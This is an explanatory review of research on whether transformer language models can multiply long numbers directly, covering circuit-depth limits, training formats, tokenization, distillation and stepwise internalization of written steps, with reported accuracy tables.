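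Here $x$ is a random problem of length $n$ and $y(x)$ is its correct answer. $C$ ranges over all circuits that are built from TC⁰ gates, have depth at most $d$ and at most $n^s$ gates, and may use random bits.

Multiplication is in TC⁰, so a fixed number of layers can in principle solve it without written steps, although a particular model may still fall short. If the highest accuracy that a fixed number of layers can reach on a task stays below 100% as the problems get longer, any accuracy above that limit has to come from written steps.

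The proof covers a fixed number of passes through a model. Assembling the input for a pass only involves copying, the pass itself is a TC⁰ circuit, and picking the next token from the probabilities takes a few sums and comparisons. Each stage has a fixed depth, so the total depth of a fixed number of stages is also fixed. If someone replaces a model's written steps with text that doesn't depend on them, such as a row of dots, the original steps no longer contribute to the answer. The remaining computation is a short chain of shallow stages, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.

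The same limit applies to stepwise internalization, because the finished model still answers without intermediate steps. This does not rule out multiplication, which a shallow circuit can compute. Filler tokens, whose content is fixed in advance, make the circuit wider but not deeper, so they can only help with problems that a shallow circuit can solve. The benefit of spaces for multiplication in Satariyan and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this.

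A long product takes more than a fixed number of passes because the model writes it one token at a time. He and colleagues count those extra passes as part of the chain when the answer's length grows with the problem.

#### Experiments with rearrangements

He and colleagues tested their predictions by giving a model a list of rearrangements of five objects and asking for the combined effect of applying them in order. The rearrangements all come from a set of 60 known as the group A₅, so guessing is right one time in 60, or 1.67%. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ (in a slightly stronger sense than usual), no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing on long random lists.

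Small four-layer transformers solved lists of up to 128 rearrangements perfectly when they wrote down the combined result after each one. When unrelated text replaced those steps, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%. Models trained to write only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing.

He and colleagues also trained models to answer directly, giving them the correct running result at every position during training so that a lack of feedback couldn't explain a failure. Accuracy collapsed at 16 rearrangements with two layers and at 64 with four, while a model with eight layers still got 88.6% right at 64. On long lists, the two-, four- and eight-layer models kept track of roughly the first 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements. Depth limited how many rearrangements the models could track, but each doubling of the layers raised that limit roughly fourfold.

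The same problem with another group of 60 elements, A₄ × Z₅, is more like multiplication, because a shallow circuit can solve it with 100% accuracy. Training didn't find that circuit. On lists of 128 elements, models that answered directly got only about a quarter right, which is the accuracy they would get by working out the part of the result that doesn't depend on the order and guessing the rest. Long multiplication could also be a problem that a shallow circuit can solve but that models can't learn with this training.

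The tests of larger models are less conclusive. He and colleagues described the A₅ problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The largest got 62% of four-step problems right with written steps, and none of the models got more than 3% without them. But they did just as badly on two groups whose ceiling is 100%, so the ceiling can't explain those failures and may not be the main reason for the failures on A₅.

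On competition mathematics, replacing the written steps with filler lowered the accuracy of four models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows how many of those problems a shallow circuit could solve, so some of the loss may come from what these models haven't learned to solve directly rather than from a limit on what shallow circuits can compute.

### Short numbers and ordinary training

All of these limits concern what happens as the input grows without bound. For any single length, a large enough circuit can store every answer in a table, which for pairs of four-digit numbers would have 81 million entries. This is why He and colleagues fix the depth and the power of $n$ before they let the length grow. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise warn that their theorem doesn't rule out a transformer solving hard problems on short inputs.

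Even for nested expressions, the limit may be far beyond the lengths people use. NC¹ circuits need depth that grows only with the logarithm of the length, so doubling an expression's length adds a roughly constant number of levels. A model with dozens of layers might have enough depth for long expressions if training could make good use of it.

The positive results show that a fixed number of layers can multiply using weights the researchers chose for the purpose, but the proofs don't guarantee that training will produce weights close to those.

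Other kinds of network can avoid the limit on depth. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, trained a cellular automaton to multiply by repeating one local rule, with more repetitions for longer numbers. But depth need not be the obstacle at four digits, since Bai and colleagues' small transformer failed when trained only on answers and succeeded after stepwise internalization. Both results are compatible with every theorem above.

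## Training on questions and answers alone

The simplest way to test whether a network can learn to multiply is to train it on a huge number of problems with their answers. In *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained four transformers from scratch only on arithmetic and called them MathGLM. The smallest has 10 million weights and 15 layers, and the largest has 2 billion weights and 40 layers. On addition and subtraction, the largest reaches the "almost 100% accuracy" that the abstract reports for multi-digit arithmetic, but on multiplication it does not.

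### Two conditions in one model

A script generated up to 50 million training records. Each record is an expression with at most ten operations, which can include addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. The numbers can be integers, decimals, fractions or percentages, and they can be negative. The models read one digit per token.

The researchers first trained the models on numbers of up to five digits. When the models did well on those, the researchers added 50,000 records with numbers of 5 to 12 digits and trained for another 20,000 steps. These records made up only about a thousandth of the data. Training on easy problems before hard ones is called *curriculum learning*.

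If an expression has several operations, MathGLM carries them out one at a time and rewrites the expression after each, as in 6 × 5 × 4 = 30 × 4 = 120. These are written steps, but nothing in the training data shows how to work out 30 × 4. If the question is a single multiplication, such as 8,757,755 × 907,644, the model writes the product immediately. So it multiplies any two integers without intermediate steps, even in the middle of a written solution.

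On 9,592 test expressions, most of them with several operations, the largest model got 93.03% right with written steps and 40.76% without. The 500-million-weight model got 89.57% and 31.96%. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they trained separate models to answer these expressions directly. If they didn't, the lower scores may be partly due to an unfamiliar format. The drop is consistent with the theory of nested operations, but these expressions are too short to test it.

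GPT-4 got 18.84% on the same test. The comparison favours MathGLM, because the test expressions came from the same generator as its training data. On MATH 401, a set of arithmetic problems from other researchers, the largest MathGLM had a much smaller lead, scoring 89.44% to GPT-4's 83.54%.

### How close to 100%

BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models, includes problems with a single integer operation, so it measures MathGLM's direct answers. The scores below are percentages for multiplying two numbers of equal length.

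| Digits in each number | 10M weights | 100M | 500M | 2B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0 | 100 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| 3 | 77.8 | 91.4 | 93.7 | 98.3 | 30.3 |
| 4 | 79.7 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 94.9 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 89.9 | 0.0 |

The largest model can't have memorized its five-digit answers. There are 8.1 billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers, but the training data has only 50 million records with at most ten operations each, or at most 500 million operations in total. Model size helps here, since all four models trained on the same amount of data.

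Yang and colleagues also ran smaller tests of about 100 problems for each operation and type of number. The largest model got 100% on every kind of addition and at least 96% on every kind of subtraction and division. In multiplication it got 84% on integers, 98% on negative integers and 33% on decimals. A minus sign can't make multiplication easier, so the integer and negative-integer tests probably used numbers of different lengths.

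The way answers are marked explains some of the difference between division and multiplication. An answer counts as correct if it matches the true value rounded to two decimal places. When the true value is an integer, this requires an exact match. 7,862 ÷ 87 is 90.3678..., so the model only has to produce the four digits of 90.37, whereas 7,862 × 87 = 683,994 takes six. GPT-4 got 92% on integer division and 9% on integer multiplication under the same rule. Rounding doesn't make decimal multiplication easy. One of the paper's examples is 9,765.89755 × 42,653.9773065, which is about 416,554,372.48, so the model has to get eleven digits right.

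The paper's second measure is more generous. It uses the relative error

$$\mathrm{RE} = \left|\frac{\hat{y}-y}{y}\right|$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ the correct one, and accepts any answer that is off by no more than 1%. In one test expression the model had to work out 3,626 × 8,919, which is 32,340,294, and wrote 32,330,294. The error is about 0.03%, so the final answer passes, although a digit is wrong. On the 9,592 expressions, the largest model scored 99.71% on this measure. Even the smallest scored 97.83%, when only 61.21% of its answers were correct to two decimal places. The 99.71% may be the source of the phrase "almost 100%", but it measures how good the approximations are.

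### What Goat left to written steps

Other researchers had concluded that training a model to multiply by longer numbers directly wasn't worth attempting. In *Goat*, Liu and Low (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model from Meta with 7 billion weights, on about a million arithmetic problems. They first checked which operations the model could learn to answer directly in a fixed amount of training. It learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 16 digits, the longest they trained it on, and to multiply and divide by a single digit. They classed multiplication and division by longer numbers as "unlearnable" and taught the model to write out steps for those.

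To multiply 397 by 4,429, for example, Goat splits 397 into 300 + 90 + 7 and writes down the products 1,328,700, 398,610 and 31,003. It adds the first two to get 1,727,310, then adds the third to get 1,758,313. Each step uses only operations the model can do directly. Goat got 96.9% on 4-by-4 and 96.7% on 5-by-5 multiplication in BIG-bench with these steps, slightly more than the largest MathGLM got with direct answers.

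When Liu and Low trained the model on 4-by-4 multiplication without written steps, its accuracy stayed at zero. Even on 2-by-2 multiplication, the model needed nearly ten passes through a training set containing every possible problem to get about 90% right. With written steps, it did about as well after one pass.

They also tried removing parts of the written solution for 4-by-4 problems. The model barely needed to write out how it split the number, but adding the products one at a time was crucial. This fits the idea that multiplication is hard mainly because it requires adding many partial products.

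Liu and Low say that "unlearnable" doesn't mean impossible, and the largest MathGLM's 94.9% on 4-by-4 problems supports this. MathGLM was trained from scratch on far more data, while Liu and Low built Goat by training only a small add-on to an existing model. Their classification therefore shows what was practical with that model and budget, rather than a limit on direct answers.

### Marcus's objection

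In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes the MathGLM paper's results as evidence for nearly the opposite of its title. He points out that the largest model's accuracy falls from 85.16% at five digits to 41.05% at twelve. A calculator would get 100% at every length, because its program carries out the multiplication procedure. Marcus argues that MathGLM has no such procedure, and does better on problems that resemble its training data because it generalizes by similarity. He also rejects partial credit for answers that are close but wrong.

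These figures come from expressions that mix several operations, though Marcus mistakenly introduces them as results on "5 digit multiplication problems". On 5-by-5 multiplication alone, the same model got 89.9%, and the paper gives no separate multiplication scores for longer numbers. The difference matters because one wrong operation makes the answer to a mixed expression wrong. If the expressions had five operations each, an accuracy of 97% per operation would give about 86% on whole expressions, and 84% per operation would give about 42%.

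Marcus's objection still holds after the correction, since accuracy on multiplication alone also falls as the numbers get longer. But MathGLM's training data contained very few long numbers, which could also explain the decline. Separating the two explanations requires a model properly trained on long multiplications. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained one in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, and it provides the best reply to Marcus.

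### Lining up the digits

Shen and colleagues trained a network with the 12-layer design of GPT-2 Small, starting from random weights. It has less than a tenth as many weights as the largest MathGLM. They trained it on 300,000 multiplications with answers only, going through the full set 300 times. The numbers ranged in length from one digit to a set maximum, with every length equally likely.

They changed the format of the problems in two ways. The first was *padding*, or adding leading zeros so that all numbers have the same length. With factors of up to five digits, 73866 × 1001 becomes 73866 × 01001, and the product becomes 0073939866. Padding keeps each place value at the same position in every problem. Otherwise, the positions of the digits and the multiplication sign depend on how long the numbers are, and the network has to find the units digits before it can match up digits by place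 value. The second change was to write the product in reversed digit order, as 6689393700.

The table gives the percentage of direct answers that were right when the maximum was five digits, with 100 test problems for each length.

| Format | 3-by-3 | 4-by-4 | 5-by-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67 | 8 | 1 |
| Reversed product | 100 | 28 | 2 |
| Padding | 86 | 73 | 59 |
| Padding and reversed product | 100 | 100 | 100 |

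Every row used the same network, number of examples and amount of training. For longer numbers, neither padding nor reversal was enough alone. With a maximum of ten digits, each gave 0% accuracy on 10-by-10-digit multiplication, while the two together gave 94%. With a maximum of 15 digits, the combination gave at least 99% for every pair of lengths up to 12 digits, and 84% for 15-by-15.

Accuracy is therefore almost flat up to twelve digits, whereas Marcus would expect it to decline. Generalizing by similarity can hardly explain this, because changing a single digit of a factor changes the product, and the network was trained on only 300,000 problems of all lengths, while there are more than $10^{23}$ pairs of twelve-digit numbers. It must have learned something close to a general method for numbers of these lengths.

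The reply is only partial, because the method doesn't extend to every length. Padding fixes the maximum length in advance, and the multiplication tests never went beyond it. When Shen and colleagues raised the maximum to 20 digits, the network solved 81% of 4-by-4-digit problems but only 2% of 5-by-5-digit problems. Marcus is right that a calculator doesn't fail like this, but a maximum length isn't in itself a sign that a network lacks an algorithm. The transformers that Feng, Yang and colleagues constructed to multiply also have a maximum length, and they carry out an algorithm by design.

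It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to a general-purpose model, since people don't pad numbers or write them backwards. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues mixed dialogues about addition, few of which had long numbers, with 120,000 bare additions. The network got 98% of five-digit sums right when they stood alone but only 12% in dialogues, no better than after training on dialogues alone. Putting random spaces into the bare additions raised the score in dialogues to 82%, and removing the position encoding raised it to 99%. Shen and colleagues attribute the low score to the network tying its method to the fixed positions of the digits in the bare additions. The regular format that helps with long multiplications can therefore make the skill harder to use elsewhere.

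### One token for a whole number

The way a model splits numbers into tokens also affects how easily it can line up their digits. GPT-4 reads numbers in groups of up to three digits, starting from the left, so 74815 becomes 748 and 15. Liu and Low found that GPT-4 got 94.1% of sums right when adding two 16-digit numbers but only 9.4% when adding a 16-digit and an 8-digit number. They suggest the tokens may be the reason. A 16-digit number ends in a group of one digit and an 8-digit number in a group of two, so the groups don't match up.

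Liu and Low attribute Goat's results mainly to LLaMA's use of one token per digit. Several other models they trained on the same data, such as Bloom and OPT, struggled even with addition. Those models also differ from LLaMA in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization.

Some researchers have gone in the other direction and put the whole number into one token. Kreitner and colleagues describe two earlier methods. In xVal, the network gets a special number token multiplied by the value of the number. FoNE instead represents the number by sine and cosine waves of different lengths. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* gives a recent version of this encoding, whose main part is

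$$\phi(x) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi |x|}{T_i},\ \sin\frac{2\pi |x|}{T_i}\right]_i$$

where the periods $T_i$ are powers of ten, from a thousandth to a trillion. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), two further terms give the number's rough size and its sign. One of its two designs replaces the number's usual representation with this encoding, and the other keeps the text tokens and adds the encoding to them.

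Each period works like a clock face. On a clock with a period of 10, the number 47 is 0.7 of the way round, which gives its last digit. On a clock with a period of 100, it is 0.47 of the way round. To add 38, the network turns each hand further. The first hand moves 0.8 of a turn, from 0.7 to 1.5, which leaves it at 0.5, so the last digit is 5. The second moves 0.38 of a turn, from 0.47 to 0.85, so the last two digits are 85. Each clock gives the right position without needing a carry from another.

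Multiplication is harder in this form. To find 47 × 38 on the clock with a period of 100, the network would have to turn the hand by 0.47 of a circle 38 times, which is 17.86 turns and leaves the hand at 0.86. This correctly gives the last two digits of the product, 1,786, but any error in the 0.47 is also multiplied by 38. If the network read 0.471 instead, the result would be off by nearly 4 out of 100. Longer numbers would need far greater precision.

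Kreitner and colleagues consider both xVal and FoNE unsuitable. Their alternative, BitTokens, gives the network the bits that a computer uses to store the number. Binary makes the partial products simple, but the network still has to add the columns and handle the carries.

Ordinary language models develop wave-like representations of numbers without anyone designing them. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports these patterns in how GPT-2-XL and other models represent number tokens. Models that learned addition from scratch were less accurate, but giving them a pretrained model's representations of number tokens fixed this. So good number representations can make up for some missing training, at least in addition.

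A wave pattern alone is weak evidence of a useful representation, though. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number tokens of several kinds of network. The same periods appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text. Even when the pattern is strong, a simple linear rule may fail to recover a number's last digit, depending on what else the tokens contain.

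Representing each number as a single token also reduces the computation available for a direct answer, because the model has to work out the whole product in one pass through its layers instead of one pass per digit.

### Easy problems in the mix

The choice of training problems can matter as much as their format. Shen and colleagues kept the padding and the reversed products, used numbers of up to ten digits, and varied how often a number had only one digit. The first column below shows the share of training problems in which at least one of the two numbers has a single digit, calculated from their settings. The other columns show the percentage of direct answers that were correct.

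| Problems with a one-digit number | 5-by-5 | 6-by-6 | 10-by-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| 8% | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| 4% | 97 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the share of training problems with a one-digit number was cut from 8% to 4%, the network could no longer multiply ten-digit numbers. Without any such problems, it failed at almost everything and got only 63% of two-digit by two-digit problems right. Problems with a one-digit number probably help because the network can learn to multiply digits and pass on carries before it has to add up whole columns.

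The failure with a maximum of 20 digits must have another cause as well, since about 10% of those problems had a one-digit number, a larger share than was enough when the maximum was ten. The network trained on them multiplied three-digit numbers by numbers of up to 18 digits almost perfectly. It failed when both numbers had four digits or more, so the number of partial products in a column seems to have been a bigger obstacle than length. Each combination of lengths also had fewer examples, because the same 300,000 problems covered 400 combinations instead of 100. Shen and colleagues did not tune their settings and think that more data or a better mix of lengths might help.

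Qiu and colleagues saw a similar effect in 5-by-5 multiplication. In their easy problems, only one digit of the second number could vary and the rest were zeros, as in 57257 × 00002. They combined a larger share of easy problems with reversed products and more layers, and measured direct answers.

| Changes to a one-layer transformer | 5-by-5 products right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Reversed product | 0.0% |
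| More easy problems | 0.0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers, reversed product | 8.7% |
| More layers, more easy problems | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

No change raised accuracy much on its own. The models in the last two rows probably also differ in depth, because a separate comparison lists 64.9% for an eight-layer model and 99.9% for a twelve-layer one. This difference hardly changes the effect of reversal, since reversing the product raised accuracy from 64.9% to 99.6% at eight layers. With reversed products, a two-layer model reached 33.6% and a four-layer model 97.4%.

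A model trained only on full 5-by-5 problems also did badly on multiplication by a single digit, so it hadn't learned the basic rules from the harder problems. Too many easy problems lowered accuracy as well, because the model then had too little practice with the hard ones.

In another test, Qiu and colleagues trained one-layer models with reversed products and let only some digits of the second number vary. The model got 99.3% of the products right when only the units digit varied, but 22.0% when the ten-thousands digit varied too. In the second case, most errors were in two digits of the result, the only places where the two rows of the multiplication fully overlap. The model got these digits right 34% and 43% of the time, and every other digit at least 96% of the time. It could evidently work out each row but had trouble adding them.

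The 99.9% figure still needs an independent check. According to the paper, training took 2,000 steps with 64 problems each, or 128,000 problems. Shen and colleagues trained their network on about 90 million, counting repetitions, which is about 700 times as many. The tasks differ, but that gap is surprisingly large.

Both groups mixed easy and hard problems throughout training, whereas MathGLM's curriculum began with short numbers and added long ones later. Neither experiment compares the two approaches, so the evidence supports including easy problems but doesn't show that their order matters.

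A lack of easy problems may also explain why Bai and colleagues' small transformer failed at 4-by-4 multiplication after answer-only training. But a network trained on easy problems doesn't always learn to apply what it learns from them to harder ones. Shen and colleagues' network got only 2% of 5-by-5 problems right when trained with reversed products, no padding and a maximum of five digits. When they replaced the second number with its last digit in every third training problem, accuracy rose to 17%.

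They then kept both numbers in full but put a new symbol between them, which meant "multiply the first number by the last digit of the second". For 65,125 and 15,306, the answer would be 65,125 × 6 = 390,750, which is the first row of long multiplication for the full problem. Accuracy on ordinary 5-by-5 multiplication rose to 98%, although the network still answered directly. When the numbers had up to six digits, both versions failed on the longest problems.

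## Training with written steps that are then removed

Easy problems helped Shen and colleagues' network because they gave it practice with parts of a long multiplication. Written steps can give the same kind of practice within a single problem, because they show each row of the calculation and the running total. A model trained this way normally has to write the steps when it answers, but researchers have found ways to train a model on the steps and still have it answer directly.

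### Copying a teacher's internal states

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, used a network's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. When a model writes out a calculation, its hidden states carry information about the intermediate results. The researchers passed this information on by *distillation*, which means training one network to reproduce what another has worked out. They used three networks with the same number of layers:

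1. The *teacher* learns to multiply with written steps.
2. The *student* learns to give the answer from the question and a selection of the teacher's hidden states, without seeing the steps themselves.
3. The *emulator* learns to predict those hidden states from the question alone.

The researchers then connected the emulator to the student and trained the pair to produce correct answers. The finished system uses both networks but not the teacher, and it answers directly, without writing anything first.

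The student gets one hidden state per layer. The first layer's state comes from the start of the written steps, the second layer's from a little further on, and the last layer's from near the end. The layers are meant to do the computation that the steps would otherwise write out. With GPT-2 Small, this selection gave 100% accuracy on 4-by-4 validation problems, compared with 29.9% when all the states came from the first token, and 57.6% or 84.4% when they all came from a single layer, depending on the layer.

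The table gives the percentage of direct answers that were right on the test problems.

| Model | Layers | 4-by-4, answer-only training | 4-by-4, distillation | 5-by-5, answer-only training | 5-by-5, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 29 | 97 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 76 | 96 | 2 | 96 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 34 | not reported | 1 | not reported |

Deng and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 Small has too few layers for the intermediate calculations in 5-by-5 multiplication. The written steps take 75 tokens at five digits, compared with 47 at four. If the selected states are evenly spaced, GPT-2 Small gets one about every seven of those 75 tokens, and GPT-2 Medium one about every three. But a simpler method soon brought GPT-2 Small, with the same 12 layers, to 95% accuracy on 5-by-5 problems, so the number of layers was an obstacle only for distillation.

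### Removing the steps a few tokens at a time

Deng and colleagues introduced the simpler method, stepwise internalization, in 2024. It needs only one network, which first learns to multiply with written steps. The researchers then delete the steps from the training examples, starting from the beginning, while training continues.

If $x$ is the question, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the tokens of the written steps and $y$ is the answer, training starts by minimizing the loss

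$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{1:m} \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. A lower loss means that the network assigns a higher probability to the correct steps and answer. After the removal of $s(t)$ tokens, the loss becomes

$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{1+\min(s(t),m):m} \mid x)$$

so the network learns to continue from the question straight to the remaining steps. Once $s(t)$ reaches $m$, only the answer is left. The number of removed tokens grows at a steady rate:

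$$s(t) = \left\lfloor \Delta \frac{t}{T} \right\rfloor$$

Here $t$ counts the updates to the weights, $T$ is the number of updates in one *epoch* (a full pass through the training data), and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens removed per epoch. For multiplication, Deng and colleagues set $\Delta$ to 8. They had 808,000 training problems for each length, so they removed one more token after every 101,000 problems.

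The paper's example is 12 × 34. The digits of every number are reversed, so the question appears as 2 1 × 4 3 and the answer, 408, appears as 8 0 4. The written steps are the two partial products, 48 and 360.

| Stage | Written steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

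By stage 2, the model no longer writes any digits of 48, but it still has to include it in the sum. In stage 5 it writes only the 3 of 360 before the answer, and in stage 6 it answers directly.

Training was unstable at first because each removal suddenly changes what the model has to produce. Deng and colleagues made two additions to deal with this. The first was to clear AdamW's running record of earlier adjustments whenever they removed another token. AdamW, the procedure that adjusts the weights, uses this record to scale new adjustments, and the record becomes misleading when the loss changes abruptly.

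The second addition, *removal smoothing*, sometimes removes a few more tokens than the schedule requires. The number of extra tokens, $o$, is random:

$$P(o) \propto e^{-\lambda o}$$

With their setting of $\lambda = 4$, one or more extra removals happen 2% of the time. This gives the model a little practice with later stages before it reaches them.

### Direct answers up to nine digits

The next table compares GPT-2 Small's accuracy, in percent, after each kind of training.

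| Training | Condition when tested | 4-by-4 | 5-by-5 | 7-by-7 | 9-by-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Written steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Answer-only training | Direct answer | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distillation | Direct answer | 97 | 10 | not reported | not reported |
| Stepwise internalization | Direct answer | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |

Stepwise internalization would reduce the accuracy gap between the model and a calculator at nine digits from 100 percentage points to about 1, assuming the calculator never makes a mistake. The model also answers about 11 times as fast as the version with written steps, because it generates 246 fewer tokens.

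The 95% at five digits is also higher than the largest MathGLM's 90%. GPT-4 got 44% of 5-by-5 products right and none of the nine-digit ones, even though it wrote out steps after seeing five solved examples.

Deng and colleagues attribute the improvement over distillation to where the calculation takes place. Distillation puts all of it in the hidden states at a single position, after the end of the question, whereas with stepwise internalization the model can spread it over all the question's tokens.

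Scores probably vary by several points between training runs, since *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, the researchers' collection of code and trained models, includes a 5-by-5 model with 100% accuracy instead of 95%. The higher score at nine digits than at five or seven therefore doesn't mean that longer numbers are easier.

Each of these models handles only one length. The training data for 9-by-9-digit multiplication, for example, contains no five-digit numbers. The researchers' online demonstration, *Predicting Multiplication with GPT-2*, uses a single model trained on several lengths, but they don't report its accuracy.

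Shen and colleagues taught a 12-layer network long multiplication without written steps, using padding, reversed products and easy problems. Deng and colleagues needed a worked solution to every training problem, but no easy problems.

### Changing the recipe

Deng and colleagues tested the parts of their method on 7-by-7 multiplication by changing one at a time, and none of the changed versions did as well as the full method. Even with the full method, accuracy fluctuated during training and briefly dropped to zero before it recovered.

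| Change | Effect during training |
|---|---|
| Removing 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8 | Training failed to converge |
| No removal smoothing | Accuracy fell to zero after about 50 removed tokens and didn't recover |
| No clearing of AdamW's record | Accuracy fell to zero after about 100 removed tokens and didn't recover |
| Removing steps from the end | Accuracy was much lower |

The order of removal probably matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. If training removes the last steps first, the model writes the early steps and then has only the few positions before the answer to work out the rest. If training removes the earliest steps first, the model can work them out while it reads the question.

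Removal smoothing appears to matter a surprising amount, given that it affects only 2% of the training examples. However, the study shows one training run for each change, and runs with identical settings can end very differently. The comparisons suggest that the method is fragile, but they can't show how much each part contributes.

Two other changes had little effect on the final accuracy. In one, the remaining tokens kept their original position numbers after a removal, which made training more stable. In the other, the written steps added the rows in pairs, then added those sums in pairs, and so on, instead of keeping a running total. That version got 95% of nine-digit products right.

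### Failures at nine and eleven digits

Deng and colleagues show two nine-digit multiplication runs that differ only in their *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices made during training. After all the steps were removed, only one of the two models could multiply. Both runs used the standard removal rate of 8 tokens per epoch, although the researchers discuss this result as a problem with removing tokens too quickly. The 99% figure therefore describes a successful run, and two runs are too few to tell how often the method succeeds.

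At eleven digits, GPT-2 Small still needed to write some of the steps, in both the usual format and the paired one. When it wrote only some of them, it got over 70% of the products right and was four times as fast as with the full solution. If speed depends only on the number of tokens written, about 75 of the original 368 step tokens were left. This is still the written-steps condition, with a shorter solution. The published eleven-digit model is one of these partly trained versions and has an accuracy of 74%.

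Deng and colleagues attribute this failure to the model's limited capacity. Shen and colleagues' results make that doubtful, because a network of the same design answered eleven-digit problems directly with at least 99% accuracy. It seems more likely that suitable weights exist and that this training didn't find them.

### The cost of longer numbers

Longer numbers need longer written solutions, which training then removes a few tokens at a time. *Internalize CoT Step by Step* gives the full solution for 3,719 × 3,349 as four rows (33,471, then 148,760, then 1,115,700, then 11,157,000), with a running total in brackets after the second and third rows. With one token per digit, the rows take 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 26 tokens and the running totals take 6 + 7 = 13. Three plus signs and four brackets bring the total to 46.

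Counting the tokens in the same way for numbers of $K$ digits gives

$$3K^2 + K - 6$$

Deng and colleagues don't state this formula, but it matches all four lengths they report. Dividing the token count by 8 tokens per epoch gives the number of epochs needed to remove the steps. The epochs below and the token counts for 11 and 20 digits are calculated from the formula, not taken from their paper.

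| Digits in each number | Tokens in the written steps | Epochs needed to remove them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 6 |
| 5 | 74 | 10 |
| 7 | 148 | 19 |
| 9 | 246 | 31 |
| 11 | 368 | 46 |
| 20 | 1,214 | 152 |

In Deng and colleagues' token counts, the length of the solution grows quadratically with the number of digits, so doubling the digits makes the solution about four times as long. They write at one point that the length grows "exponentially", but elsewhere in the paper they correctly describe the growth as quadratic.

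Total training time still rises steeply with the number of digits, because longer solutions require more epochs and make each epoch slower. Removing the steps at nine digits means training on about 25 million examples, counting repetitions, or roughly 4 billion tokens. At 20 digits it would take roughly 85 billion tokens, which would almost certainly exceed the 24-hour limit on a single graphics processor that Deng and colleagues set for each run. GPT-2 can also process at most 1,024 tokens at once, so from 18 digits onwards the question, full solution and answer wouldn't fit. The researchers have published training data for up to 20 digits, but no trained model for more than 11.

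Removing tokens faster would require less training, but the run that removed 16 tokens per epoch failed. Deng and colleagues suggest adjusting the removal rate to the model's performance during training.

### A two-layer model

Bai and colleagues used the same method to train their small transformer to 100% accuracy on 4-by-4 multiplication. The model had two layers, started from random weights instead of GPT-2's, and trained on 80,800 problems, a tenth as many as GPT-2 Small. They again removed 8 tokens per epoch, so the steps were gone during the sixth epoch, and training took 13 epochs.

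The method therefore doesn't depend on what GPT-2 had already learned from text. The replication isn't fully independent, though, because two of its authors, Deng and Shieber, also developed the method.

With answer-only training, neither 60 epochs nor a 12-layer network raised accuracy above about 1%. GPT-2 Small may have done better because it was pretrained on text or because it was trained on ten times as many problems.

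Bai and colleagues also taught the two-layer network the intermediate results without writing them down. They trained it on questions and answers, but added a second loss for each digit of the answer. This loss penalized errors in a linear prediction of the column sum plus the incoming carry, $s_k + r_{k-1}$, made from the output of two of the network's attention units. The model then got 99% of 4-by-4 products right when answering directly.

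So intermediate results can help a network learn even if it never writes them. But with this approach, researchers must know which quantities matter and build them into the training, whereas stepwise internalization can use any worked solution.

### Running totals and secret positions

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied the method in *Learning through Internalization*, using simpler tasks that they could repeat many times. In the main task, a transformer adds 15 to 25 numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. If that number is 7 and the model adds 3, 5 and 6, the running totals are 3, 1 and 0. The written steps list every running total, and training removes them starting with the first.

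Models learned this easily with written steps and failed with answer-only training. Stepwise internalization often worked. Across 30 random seeds for each setting, runs typically ended with either high accuracy or accuracy no better than guessing. Deng and colleagues' two nine-digit runs fit this pattern. Averaging accuracy over runs would hide the split, and Tsilivis and colleagues instead report the share of runs that exceed 95% accuracy.

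They also varied the shape of the network while keeping the number of weights roughly constant. Wider networks succeeded more often than deeper ones, and networks with 25 layers did poorly at adding 25 numbers. Some networks with a single layer succeeded. This is evidence against the idea behind distillation, that each layer takes over one or more of the written steps. The models seem to learn a different calculation that runs largely in parallel.

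Models also found it harder to internalize the steps for finding a remainder when the divisor was a prime number such as 11 or 13 than when it was 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that this is because a network can split a remainder into simpler parts when the divisor has small factors, which a prime lacks. For example, a total's last digit is its remainder after division by 10, which can be worked out from whether the total is odd or even and its remainder after division by 5. If the total is odd and the remainder after division by 5 is 2, the last digit must be 7.

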